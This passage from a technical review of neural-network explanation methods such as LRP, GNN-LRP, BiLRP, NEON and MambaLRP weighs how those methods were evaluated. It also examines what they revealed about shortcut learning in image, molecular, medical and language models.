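Deleting five words from a ten-word sentence often breaks its grammar. The network learned from intact phrases and sentences, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from the damage to the sentence rather than the loss of a particular word. Poerner and colleagues had raised this objection, and Arras and colleagues accept it. Deleting words in random order damages sentences too, so comparing the fall in accuracy with the fall under random deletion is more informative than looking at the fall alone.

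### Adding and removing nodes

For graphs, Schnake and colleagues used two tasks. The activation task starts with an empty graph and adds nodes one at a time to raise the output as quickly as possible. The pruning task starts with the full graph and removes nodes while trying to change the output as little as possible. The activation score is the average output over all steps, so higher is better. The pruning score is the average absolute change from the original output over all steps, so lower is better.

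Node scores give each node a fixed contribution, whatever else is in the graph. With walk scores, the value of a node depends on which other nodes are present. If $R_G$ is the total relevance of all walks that stay within the subgraph $G$, and $G_0$ is the full graph, the next node to add or remove is

$$V_{\text{add}} = \arg\max_{V \notin G} R_{G \cup \{V\}}, \qquad V_{\text{remove}} = \arg\min_{V \in G} \big| R_{G_0} - R_{G \setminus \{V\}} \big|$$

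Suppose the graph so far contains only node A of the path A–B–C. Adding B would raise the walk total from 1 to 8, but adding C would raise it only to 2, so B comes next. The outputs along this sequence are 1, 8 and 17, which average 8.7. Adding C before B would give 1, 2 and 17, an average of 6.7.

The first step shows a weakness of this procedure. Each node alone has a walk total of 1, so walk scores don't distinguish B, the centre of the graph, from the other nodes, although the ordinary node scores of 5, 7 and 5 do. Schnake and colleagues point out that adding one node at a time can therefore underrate walk-based methods. They suggest choosing a node by its overall relevance at regular intervals instead.

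The next table gives the activation scores. GNN-GI is the baseline that scores walks with nested Gradient × Input steps. Node-level LRP is ordinary LRP applied back to the nodes' starting features. The image network is VGG-16, treated as a graph network on a grid of 14 × 14 locations.

| Network | Node-level LRP | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs, GCN | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
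| Synthetic graphs, GIN | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Synthetic graphs, spectral | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| Molecules, energy | 10.39 | 10.47 | 10.47 | 10.41 | 8.00 |
| Molecules, dipole moment | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Images, VGG-16 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | – | 7.90 |

GNN-LRP led or tied everywhere except on sentiment, where GNNExplainer was slightly ahead. In the pruning task, GNN-LRP had the best score on all seven, including sentiment (20.12 against 20.37 for GNNExplainer). The choice of method made little difference on molecular energy, since every method beat the random order by more than 2 and the best and worst were only 0.08 apart. The gap was wider for the dipole moment, possibly because it depends on longer-range interactions.

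GNN-LRP combines walks with the gamma rule, and the gamma rule seems to matter at least as much to its lead as scoring walks instead of nodes. GNN-GI also scores walks, but it had lower activation scores than node-level LRP on VGG-16 and all three synthetic networks, so walks alone don't explain the lead.

The tasks also suit walk scores particularly well, because the walk total of a subgraph estimates the network's output on that subgraph, which is what the activation task measures. However, the network's output on a fragment may not mean much. A molecule that has lost half its atoms is unlike anything in the training data, so the network is extrapolating for much of the sequence.

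### Replacing pixels in a cluster member

Kauffmann and colleagues tested NEON on handwritten digits, with clusters fixed to match the ten digit classes. For standard, kernel and deep k-means, they measured how quickly the evidence for a cluster fell as they replaced pixels. The new pixels came from the image closest to the original that had zero evidence for the cluster.

NEON did better than the squared gradient and Gradient × Input for all three models. It did worse than two methods that use the same zero-evidence image as their reference. One of these is Integrated Gradients, and the other divides the output in proportion to each pixel's squared difference from the reference.

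The shared reference gives these two methods an advantage, as the earlier example with centroids (0, 0) and (4, 2) shows. The point (1, 2) belongs to the first cluster with a margin of 4, and the closest point with a margin of zero is (1.4, 2.2). Copying the first feature from that point lowers the margin by 3.2, and copying the second lowers it by 0.8. Both methods assign scores of 3.2 and 0.8, so they predict the test result exactly. If the test copied features from the midpoint (2, 1) instead, the margin would fall by 8 for the first feature and rise by 4 for the second. NEON's later midpoint rule assigns scores of 8 and −4, so it would predict the result of that test exactly.

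With ten clusters and a nonlinear model, the match is only approximate, but the bias remains, as Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge. NEON's lead over the three gradient methods is more informative, because none of them uses the test's reference. NEON also needs much less computation than the two methods that beat it, which must search for the reference separately for each image.

### MambaLRP's evaluation

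Rezaei Jafari and colleagues masked parts of the input with zeros in ten steps, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant, and recorded the raw score of the predicted class. Their measure is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. Masked inputs differ from the data the network was trained on, which distorts the score. The subtraction removes the distortion common to both orders, but not distortion that depends on which parts are missing.

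The tests covered three sizes of Mamba language model, each on four text datasets, and one image model. MambaLRP scored highest in all 13 combinations. The text columns below are for the largest language model, with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |
| LRP with a special rule for normalisation only | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
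| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | 0.209 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |

MambaAttr and Attention Rollout treat Mamba's state update as a form of attention, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The negative scores for SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input on biographies mean that masking the words they ranked most relevant hurt the prediction less than masking those they ranked least relevant.

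The researchers also removed MambaLRP's three repairs one at a time. On photographs, the score fell from 4.715 to 0.144 without the state update repair, to 4.022 without the gate repair, and to 4.618 without the SiLU activation repair. Replacing the half rule at the gate with signal-take-all gave 3.592, lower than the score with the gate unrepaired. Signal-take-all conserves relevance while the unrepaired gate doubles it, so conservation alone can't explain MambaLRP's success.

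### Comparisons by other researchers

The people who designed these methods also ran the tests above and chose the baselines, settings and replacements. Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller co-authored all four evaluations. Other groups have reported more mixed results.

In *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) applied LRP to an LSTM that summarizes news articles. They used signal-take-all for the gates and for the attention mechanism, which weights the words of the article at each step. For each of the first 50 words in a summary, they produced a relevance map over the article. The 50 maps were almost identical, even though the attention weights changed drastically from word to word. In one example, the summary repeatedly mentioned a video, but the maps didn't highlight the word "video" in the article.

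Tuckey and colleagues suggest that the network passes most of its information through the LSTM's state and uses attention only for small adjustments. Their propagation rule may also have contributed, because it spreads each neuron's bias evenly over the neuron's inputs.

To check the maps, the researchers averaged each word's absolute relevance across all 50 and deleted either the most or the least relevant words. For an article about a plane crash, deleting the top 7% turned the summary into a repeated placeholder for unknown words, while deleting the bottom 7% left it readable. For an article about executions, the choice of which words to delete made much less difference. LRP therefore reflected how the network used its input for some articles but not for others, and neither article's map had looked more convincing before the test. The study is small and informal. The researchers judged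 the damage by reading the summaries, which were already poor, and did not compute a score over many articles.

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues published a much larger comparison of graph explanations. They tested eight methods on ten tasks with two-layer networks and produced about two million explanations. They excluded GNN-LRP, so their results concern ordinary LRP. They deleted edges outright but replaced node features with values from a typical example with a different prediction, so each new value was at least realistic. Their measure, pertinence, is the share of steps at which deletion by relevance lowers the output more than deletion in a random order. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or less if there are many ties, because ties count as failures.

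| Task | LRP, features | Gradient × Input, features | LRP, edges | Gradient × Input, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Predicting a number for a node | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Classifying edges | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Predicting a number for an edge | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

LRP trails Gradient × Input on every task, and on edges it is sometimes barely better than chance. Gradients are much less noisy in a two-layer network than in a deep one, which reduces LRP's usual advantage. That doesn't explain why LRP does so much worse, since the plain rule would give nearly the same scores as Gradient × Input in a simple ReLU network. The software's propagation rules, or the attention layers in some of the networks, may be responsible.

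For state space models, the best outside evidence comes from Kakati and Puhan, whose method, MambaLIFT, competes with MambaLRP. They chose their settings on 1,000 photographs and compared the methods on another 1,000, using two sizes of VMamba. MambaLRP conserved relevance less well than in its original evaluation. The sum of its relevance scores typically differed from the class score by 31% on the smaller model and 19% on the larger one, probably because VMamba has more layers with added constants, which absorb relevance.

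Kakati and Puhan found that MambaLIFT led on both models with mean-colour replacement. MambaLRP's developers had used the same replacement, since they set pixels to zero, which is the mean colour in a normalised image. With blurring, the two methods were statistically equivalent on the larger model. On the smaller one, the researchers could conclude only that MambaLIFT was not worse by more than 0.10. Blurring keeps a region's rough colour and brightness, so the altered image stays closer to a real photograph than one with flat patches.

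## What the explanations revealed in trained models, and how the findings were checked

Researchers can check what an explanation of a trained model suggests even when the correct explanation is unknown. The strongest check is to change the feature that seems to matter, or the part of the model that detects it, and see whether the predictions change as expected. A weaker check is to compare the explanation with what experts already know. Some published findings have had neither check and rely on how convincing the explanation looks.

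### The logo on garbage trucks

In 2024, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models. The effects are named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's gestures. The study examined image models that learn without class labels and turn each photograph into an embedding. Other developers train small classifiers on these embeddings, so a flaw in the original model can spread to all the classifiers. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes such models as a single point of failure. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

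The researchers used BiLRP to explain why CLIP's embeddings of two garbage truck photographs were similar. Part of the similarity came from a text logo in the lower left corner of both photographs. In SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two other models trained without labels, the similarity came from the trucks.

To test this, they trained classifiers on each model's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test photographs. A classifier that relies on the logo to recognize garbage trucks should then mistake other trucks for garbage trucks. The CLIP classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while no other model's accuracy fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. Other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks made up 55% of the CLIP classifier's errors, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

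They then repaired CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. A feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, logo on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

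Adding the logo changed the predictions, and removing the text detectors almost eliminated the effect. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on text, and it would hold even if BiLRP were unreliable in general.

The problem could also have been found without BiLRP. Earlier work on classifiers trained with labels had already linked logos to the garbage truck class, so someone who knew of it could have tested for the problem directly by pasting logos. The researchers also plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. Photographs with and without a logo formed separate clusters for CLIP but not for the other models. However, one must already suspect the logo to make such a plot. BiLRP doesn't require this, but someone still has to look at the right pair of photographs and recognise that the logo is irrelevant.

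### Fine detail in product inspection

The same study examined a simple anomaly detector called D2Neighbors, which scores a photograph by a soft minimum of its squared pixel distances to photographs of flawless products. Its F1 score was above 0.9 on five of the 15 products in MVTec-AD, a standard inspection dataset. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

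Most of the relevance fell on the defects, but a noticeable part fell on the background. Kauffmann and colleagues used a virtual layer to express the explanation in terms of frequencies. They found that the background relevance came mainly from high frequencies, which represent fine detail such as the stripes in wood, specks on pills and the individual bristles of a toothbrush.

If the detector relies on fine detail, its scores should change when that detail disappears. The researchers had shrunk the original photographs with a crude method that leaves a lot of pixel noise. For the test, they switched to a better method that smooths the image as it shrinks. As a possible fix, they also tried blurring all images before training and testing. The table gives average F1 scores for the five products.

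| Detector | Crude resizing | Better resizing | Crude resizing, with blur | Better resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With the better images, D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. Removing the noise brought every photograph closer to the training images, so all the anomaly scores fell and many defective products no longer triggered an alarm. PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a pretrained network, also lost accuracy.

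The differences between the versions of D2Neighbors fit this account. Suppose 100 background pixels each differ from a training image by 0.1, and one defective pixel differs by 2. With absolute differences, the background contributes 10 and the defect 2. With squares, the background contributes 1 and the defect 4, and with fourth powers, 0.01 and 16. The version with absolute differences, which gives the most weight to small, widespread differences, also lost the most accuracy.

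The results differed greatly between products, which the averages don't show. For D2Neighbors, the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on wood, but only from 0.92 to 0.91 on pills.

Blurring makes the results of the two resizing methods look alike, so it was almost certain to narrow the gap between them. The results on the original images are more informative. The detectors did about as well or better on them without the fine detail, so they had not needed it to find defects. Resetting the alarm threshold for the new images might also have recovered some of the lost accuracy, since all the scores had fallen.

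The frequency explanation gave a reason to test resizing, out of many possible changes such as lighting, camera angle and colour. One could also discover this weakness without the explanation, by running the detector with several resizing methods.

### Medical images from different sources

PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions, inherited CLIP's reliance on text, according to BIFOLD. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from a single hospital with 535 from a public GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID-19. For pairs of COVID-positive images, BiLRP attributed the similarity to text labels on the X-rays, not to the lungs.

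They then trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It made no errors on the hospital's X-rays but misclassified 40% of the negative images from GitHub.

An LRP explanation of the classifier showed that its negative predictions relied on marks in the upper right corner of the image. The hospital had supplied 94% of the negative training images, and the negative images from GitHub had different marks. This may explain why the classifier often failed to recognise the GitHub images as negative.

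This is weaker evidence than the logo experiment, because the researchers compared the two sources instead of removing the labels from the X-rays. The sources may also differ in their equipment and patients. The test set was also small: the 40% represents 10 errors in 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 59%. The results for CLIP make text a likely cause, but removing the labels would test this directly.

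A simple comparison of accuracy by source would have exposed the classifier's failure, and a t-SNE plot coloured by source showed that PubMedCLIP grouped images more by origin than by disease. Both checks require a record of where each image came from. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* describes a later study in which researchers at BIFOLD and the company Aignostics found that the hospital a sample came from can mislead models for microscope images of tissue. They built a benchmark called PathoROB to measure the problem. When the source is known, one can measure a model's dependence on it directly. An explanation can also point to the marks responsible.

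### People holding fish

BiLRP showed that CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all matched photographs of fish by the people holding the fish and made little use of the fish themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn. For example, SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the centre is often enough to do that.

To check whether this mattered, they trained classifiers to distinguish 16 kinds of fish and compared photographs with and without people. They reweighted the classes in the photographs with people so that the presence of people no longer indicated the kind of fish.

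| Model | All photographs | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The researchers attribute the lower accuracy of SimCLR and Barlow Twins on photographs with people to the models' focus on people. However, only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without them. Accuracy was also lower in both groups than overall, which would be impossible if all photographs counted equally, because every photograph belongs to one of the two groups. Part of the drop must therefore come from how the classes were weighted.

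The pattern of errors is better evidence. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified photographs with people, they predicted one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people more than 70% of the time. The model trained with labels did so 55% of the time.

### Comparing explanations with marked defects

Before the resizing experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues had looked for Clever Hans effects in three anomaly detectors in 2020: kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. They used the same inspection dataset, in which people have outlined every defect, and a set of altered handwritten digits. They defined

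$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}$$

Detection accuracy is the probability that the detector scores a defective item higher than a flawless one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the positive relevance and the outlined defect. Both are in percent. A detector with high detection accuracy but low explanation accuracy separates the items well, but its relevance lies mostly outside the defect. The table gives one example for each detector.

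| Detector | Product | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

On wood, the stripes dominated the explanation, and the small holes that were the defect received little relevance. The autoencoder did not respond to a large contamination in the middle of a bottle but did respond to fine structures near the edge. On the zipper, the deep model responded mainly to the border between the fabric and the white background, although the defect was in the opening.

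The researchers conclude that these errors come from the detectors' design, not from misleading patterns in the data, so more training examples wouldn't help. Stripes vary widely between pieces of wood, and kernel density estimation reacts to them because, in high dimensions, it mostly measures the distance from the average image. An autoencoder may reconstruct a contamination more easily than a complicated but normal edge. A deep one-class model uses features that may have lost the information needed to detect the defect.

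The Clever Hans score can be high for other reasons. If an outlined defect covers 100 pixels and a detector responds equally to half of them, the cosine similarity is 0.71 and the score is 29, even though the detector responds to nothing outside the defect. A faulty explanation also raises the score, and an error in the explanation can't be told apart from one in the detector by the score alone. The later resizing experiment does support the finding about wood, because a closely related detector lost more accuracy on wood than on any other product.

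The researchers also averaged the scores of the three detectors. Across all products, this combined detector was less accurate than the deep model but had a lower Clever Hans score. They expected it to generalise better but tested it only on the standard images. Its explanations still matched the outlined defects poorly.

Since the defects are outlined, one could also replace each one with flawless material and see whether the anomaly score falls. This would test, without any explanation method, how much the detector relies on the defect.

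### Choosing a layer for face recognition

Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to choose a layer of VGG-16 for comparing faces. The similarity between two faces depended almost entirely on the eyes or nose at layer 31, the last before the classifier, but on more of the face at layer 17. They suspected that the later layer had lost information needed to tell people apart, so they trained classifiers on several layers to check.

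| Dataset | Layer 5 | Layer 17 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained Facial Images, 605 classes | 45% | 62% | 19% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, 61 classes | 78% | 92% | 75% |
| Illustrations in early astronomy books, 111 classes | 93% | 98% | 96% |

The results confirmed the suspicion for both sets of faces, although the researchers had explained only one pair of images from each set. They could have chosen the layer using the classifiers alone. BiLRP suggested a reason for the difference, but the experiment didn't test whether the missing parts of the face caused it.

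### Bonds and electric poles in molecules

The molecular network SchNet receives only atoms and the distances between them, not the bond types that chemists assign. Its GNN-LRP explanations could therefore be checked for agreement with chemical knowledge that the network had never been given directly. SchNet was trained on 110,000 molecules, and GNN-LRP was used to explain its predictions for 1,000.

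A high energy here means that the molecule is hard to break apart. On average, the relevance of a bond increased with its order, from single to double to triple. This agrees with chemistry, because higher-order bonds take more energy to break. In paracetamol, the ring of carbon atoms and the higher-order bonds had positive relevance, while regions with single bonds had negative relevance. Zero energy stands for a typical molecule, so negative relevance doesn't mean that single bonds make a molecule fall apart.

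The agreement makes it unlikely that SchNet relies on something chemically absurd, but it doesn't confirm the individual scores. Higher-order bonds are shorter, so any network that associates short distances with high energy would show the same ranking. A simple regression of SchNet's predictions on the number of bonds of each type would probably show the same ranking too. GNN-LRP gives more detail, such as the contribution of a particular chain of atoms, but chemists have no agreed values to compare these contributions with.

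The researchers also explained predictions of the dipole moment, which measures the separation of positive and negative charge. The contributions lined up with the molecule's positive and negative poles, both in paracetamol and on average over 1,000 molecules. This is a modest check, because a dipole moment is a sum of charges multiplied by their positions, and any reasonable way of dividing it into contributions should show something similar.

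Separating the walks by length gave less certain results. Walks that stayed on one atom reflected how strongly that type of atom attracts electrons, and walks along one edge showed the poles clearly. Walks along two edges were hard to interpret, and walks along three edges seemed to weaken the contribution of the one-edge walks.

*Peering inside the black box* (2024), the preprint of the study by Bonneau and colleagues, applies GNN-LRP to coarse-grained models. In these models, each bead represents a group of atoms, and interactions among several beads are essential. Physicists can compare the summed contributions of pairs, triplets and larger groups of beads with the forces they expect.

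An explanation that contradicts expert knowledge is harder to interpret. In the study of cancer genes, for example, the best-known genes received little relevance, but this may only be because their input values were zero.

### Digit pairs in astronomical tables

Eberle and colleagues also wanted to find matching tables of numbers in a collection of 358 textbooks from the 15th to 17th centuries, so that historians could trace connections between the books. They built a network whose first part learned to recognise single digits from a few hundred labelled examples. The rest of the network, which has no learned weights, detects neighbouring digits and adds up the evidence for each of the 100 possible pairs, from 00 to 99. The similarity of two tables is the dot product of these totals.

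Eberle and colleagues checked the network on two tables that a person had judged to be similar. BiLRP showed that the network matched identical digit pairs, even where they appeared in different places. VGG-16 failed to distinguish different digit pairs and based part of its similarity score on the tables' borders. Eberle and colleagues argue that this one pair of tables was enough to show which model was better, whereas comparing similarity scores would have needed many labelled pairs.

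One pair can reveal a fault, such as the reliance on borders, but not how often the digit recogniser fails on other books, which may use different typefaces or be in worse condition. The explanation was also unlikely to show anything but digit pairs, because the researchers had built the network to respond only to them. A simpler check would be to compare the recogniser's output with the printed digits on a sample of pages.

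### Explanations without a further check

The GNN-LRP paper applies the method to a two-layer graph network trained to judge film reviews using the grammatical links between words. In one review, the name "Hugh Grant" counted as positive and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. In scores averaged over the whole dataset, "lewis" was one of the three most positive single words.

The average shows that the score for "lewis" isn't peculiar to one sentence, but not that the name changes predictions. One could test that by replacing the name with another. For single words, feeding each word into the network separately would probably reveal the same bias.

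Walks are more useful for phrases. A simpler model that ignores word order counted "like" as positive even after "didn't", but the graph network handled the phrase correctly. However, the graph network misjudged a sarcastic review, and the most relevant walks covered only short phrases such as "more entertained". The design also imposes this limit, because its two layers can pass information only between words at most two links apart.

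In an image, walks can show where a network combines two objects. Researchers already knew that VGG-16 recognises dumbbells partly by the arm that holds them. In one photograph, GNN-LRP's walks followed the arm and the dumbbell separately in the middle layers, then converged near the wrist in the last convolutional block. An ordinary heatmap would highlight both objects but not the place where they meet. However, each arrow in the published picture points to the average endpoint of many walks, which can lie between the objects even if few walks end there. Hiding the arm would show whether the classification depends on it, but testing where the network combines the two would require switching off the activations near the wrist.

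BiLRP also cast doubt on a measure of how well VGG-16 handles movement. Eberle and colleagues divided the average similarity of neighbouring video frames by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. This ratio rose from 2.3 at layer 5 to 4.0 at layer 31, which suggests that later layers represent a scene more consistently as people move. But BiLRP showed that part of the similarity came from objects that hardly moved, such as a corner flag behind a footballer and a small red object near a golfer. Erasing these objects and recomputing the ratio would show how much they inflate it.

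In a test of NEON on clusters, kernel k-means grouped messages from 20 newsgroups. Only 45% of the messages belonged to the most common newsgroup in their cluster, a measure called purity. The explanations suggested that the clusters were more sensible than their low purity implied. Two messages from different newsgroups shared a cluster because of words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant". A description of motorcycles and an advertisement for a car rack shared another cluster because of "bike", "car" and various brand names.

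These examples show that messages from different newsgroups can belong together, but four messages are weak evidence of the quality of all the clusters. A table of the newsgroups in each cluster would show whether related groups had merged, and a list of each cluster's most distinctive words would probably show the same themes. Unlike these summaries, NEON explains why a particular message belongs to its cluster.

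### Subjects and verbs in a language model

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, asked whether an LSTM language model finds the subject of a sentence when it chooses between a singular and a plural verb. The study used the signal-take-all rule to explain the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. The table shows results for six of the ten sentence types. In each example, the model chooses the form of the last word, a verb whose subject is in italics.

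| Example | Correct verb form | Subject has the highest absolute relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The *senators* laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The mechanic said the *manager* laughs | 96% | 55% |
| The *customer* that hates the dancer laughs | 87% | 46% |
| The *surgeon* in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The *officers* that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The *farmers* smile and swim | 99% | 25% |

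Across the ten sentence types, the two percentages had a correlation of 0.65. Hao concludes that the model does well because it identifies the subject, not because of accidental patterns in the training data. With only ten types, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.91.

There are exceptions. In the last example, the model can copy the plural from "smile", so it doesn't need to use the subject again. In the sentence about officers, most of the relevance goes to "parents" and "hate", and Hao concludes that the model doesn't find the subject in sentences like this.

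Two changes to the test sentences support parts of the analysis. The word "the" often had as much relevance as the nouns, although it is the same in the singular and plural. When Hao capitalised the first word of each sentence, accuracy on the sentences about surgeons rose from 65% to 84%, possibly because a capitalised "The" marks the next noun as a likely subject. If so, the word does help the model. The model also tended to choose "like" over "likes", perhaps because "like" can also be a preposition. Leaving out sentences with either word raised accuracy on one sentence type from 81% to 95%, but counting the model's errors would also have revealed this problem.

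Poerner and colleagues had used a similar task to test explanations, assuming that the network finds the subject. Hao instead assumes that LRP is reliable and uses it to test the network. If the subject has low relevance, either the network or the explanation could be at fault. Results on the simplest sentences suggest that the explanation is sometimes at fault. In sentences like "The senators laugh", only "senators" indicates the number, and the model always chose the right verb, yet "The" had higher relevance than "senators" in about 35% of cases. Changing one noun at a time from singular to plural and recording which verb the model prefers would measure its reliance on each noun without LRP.
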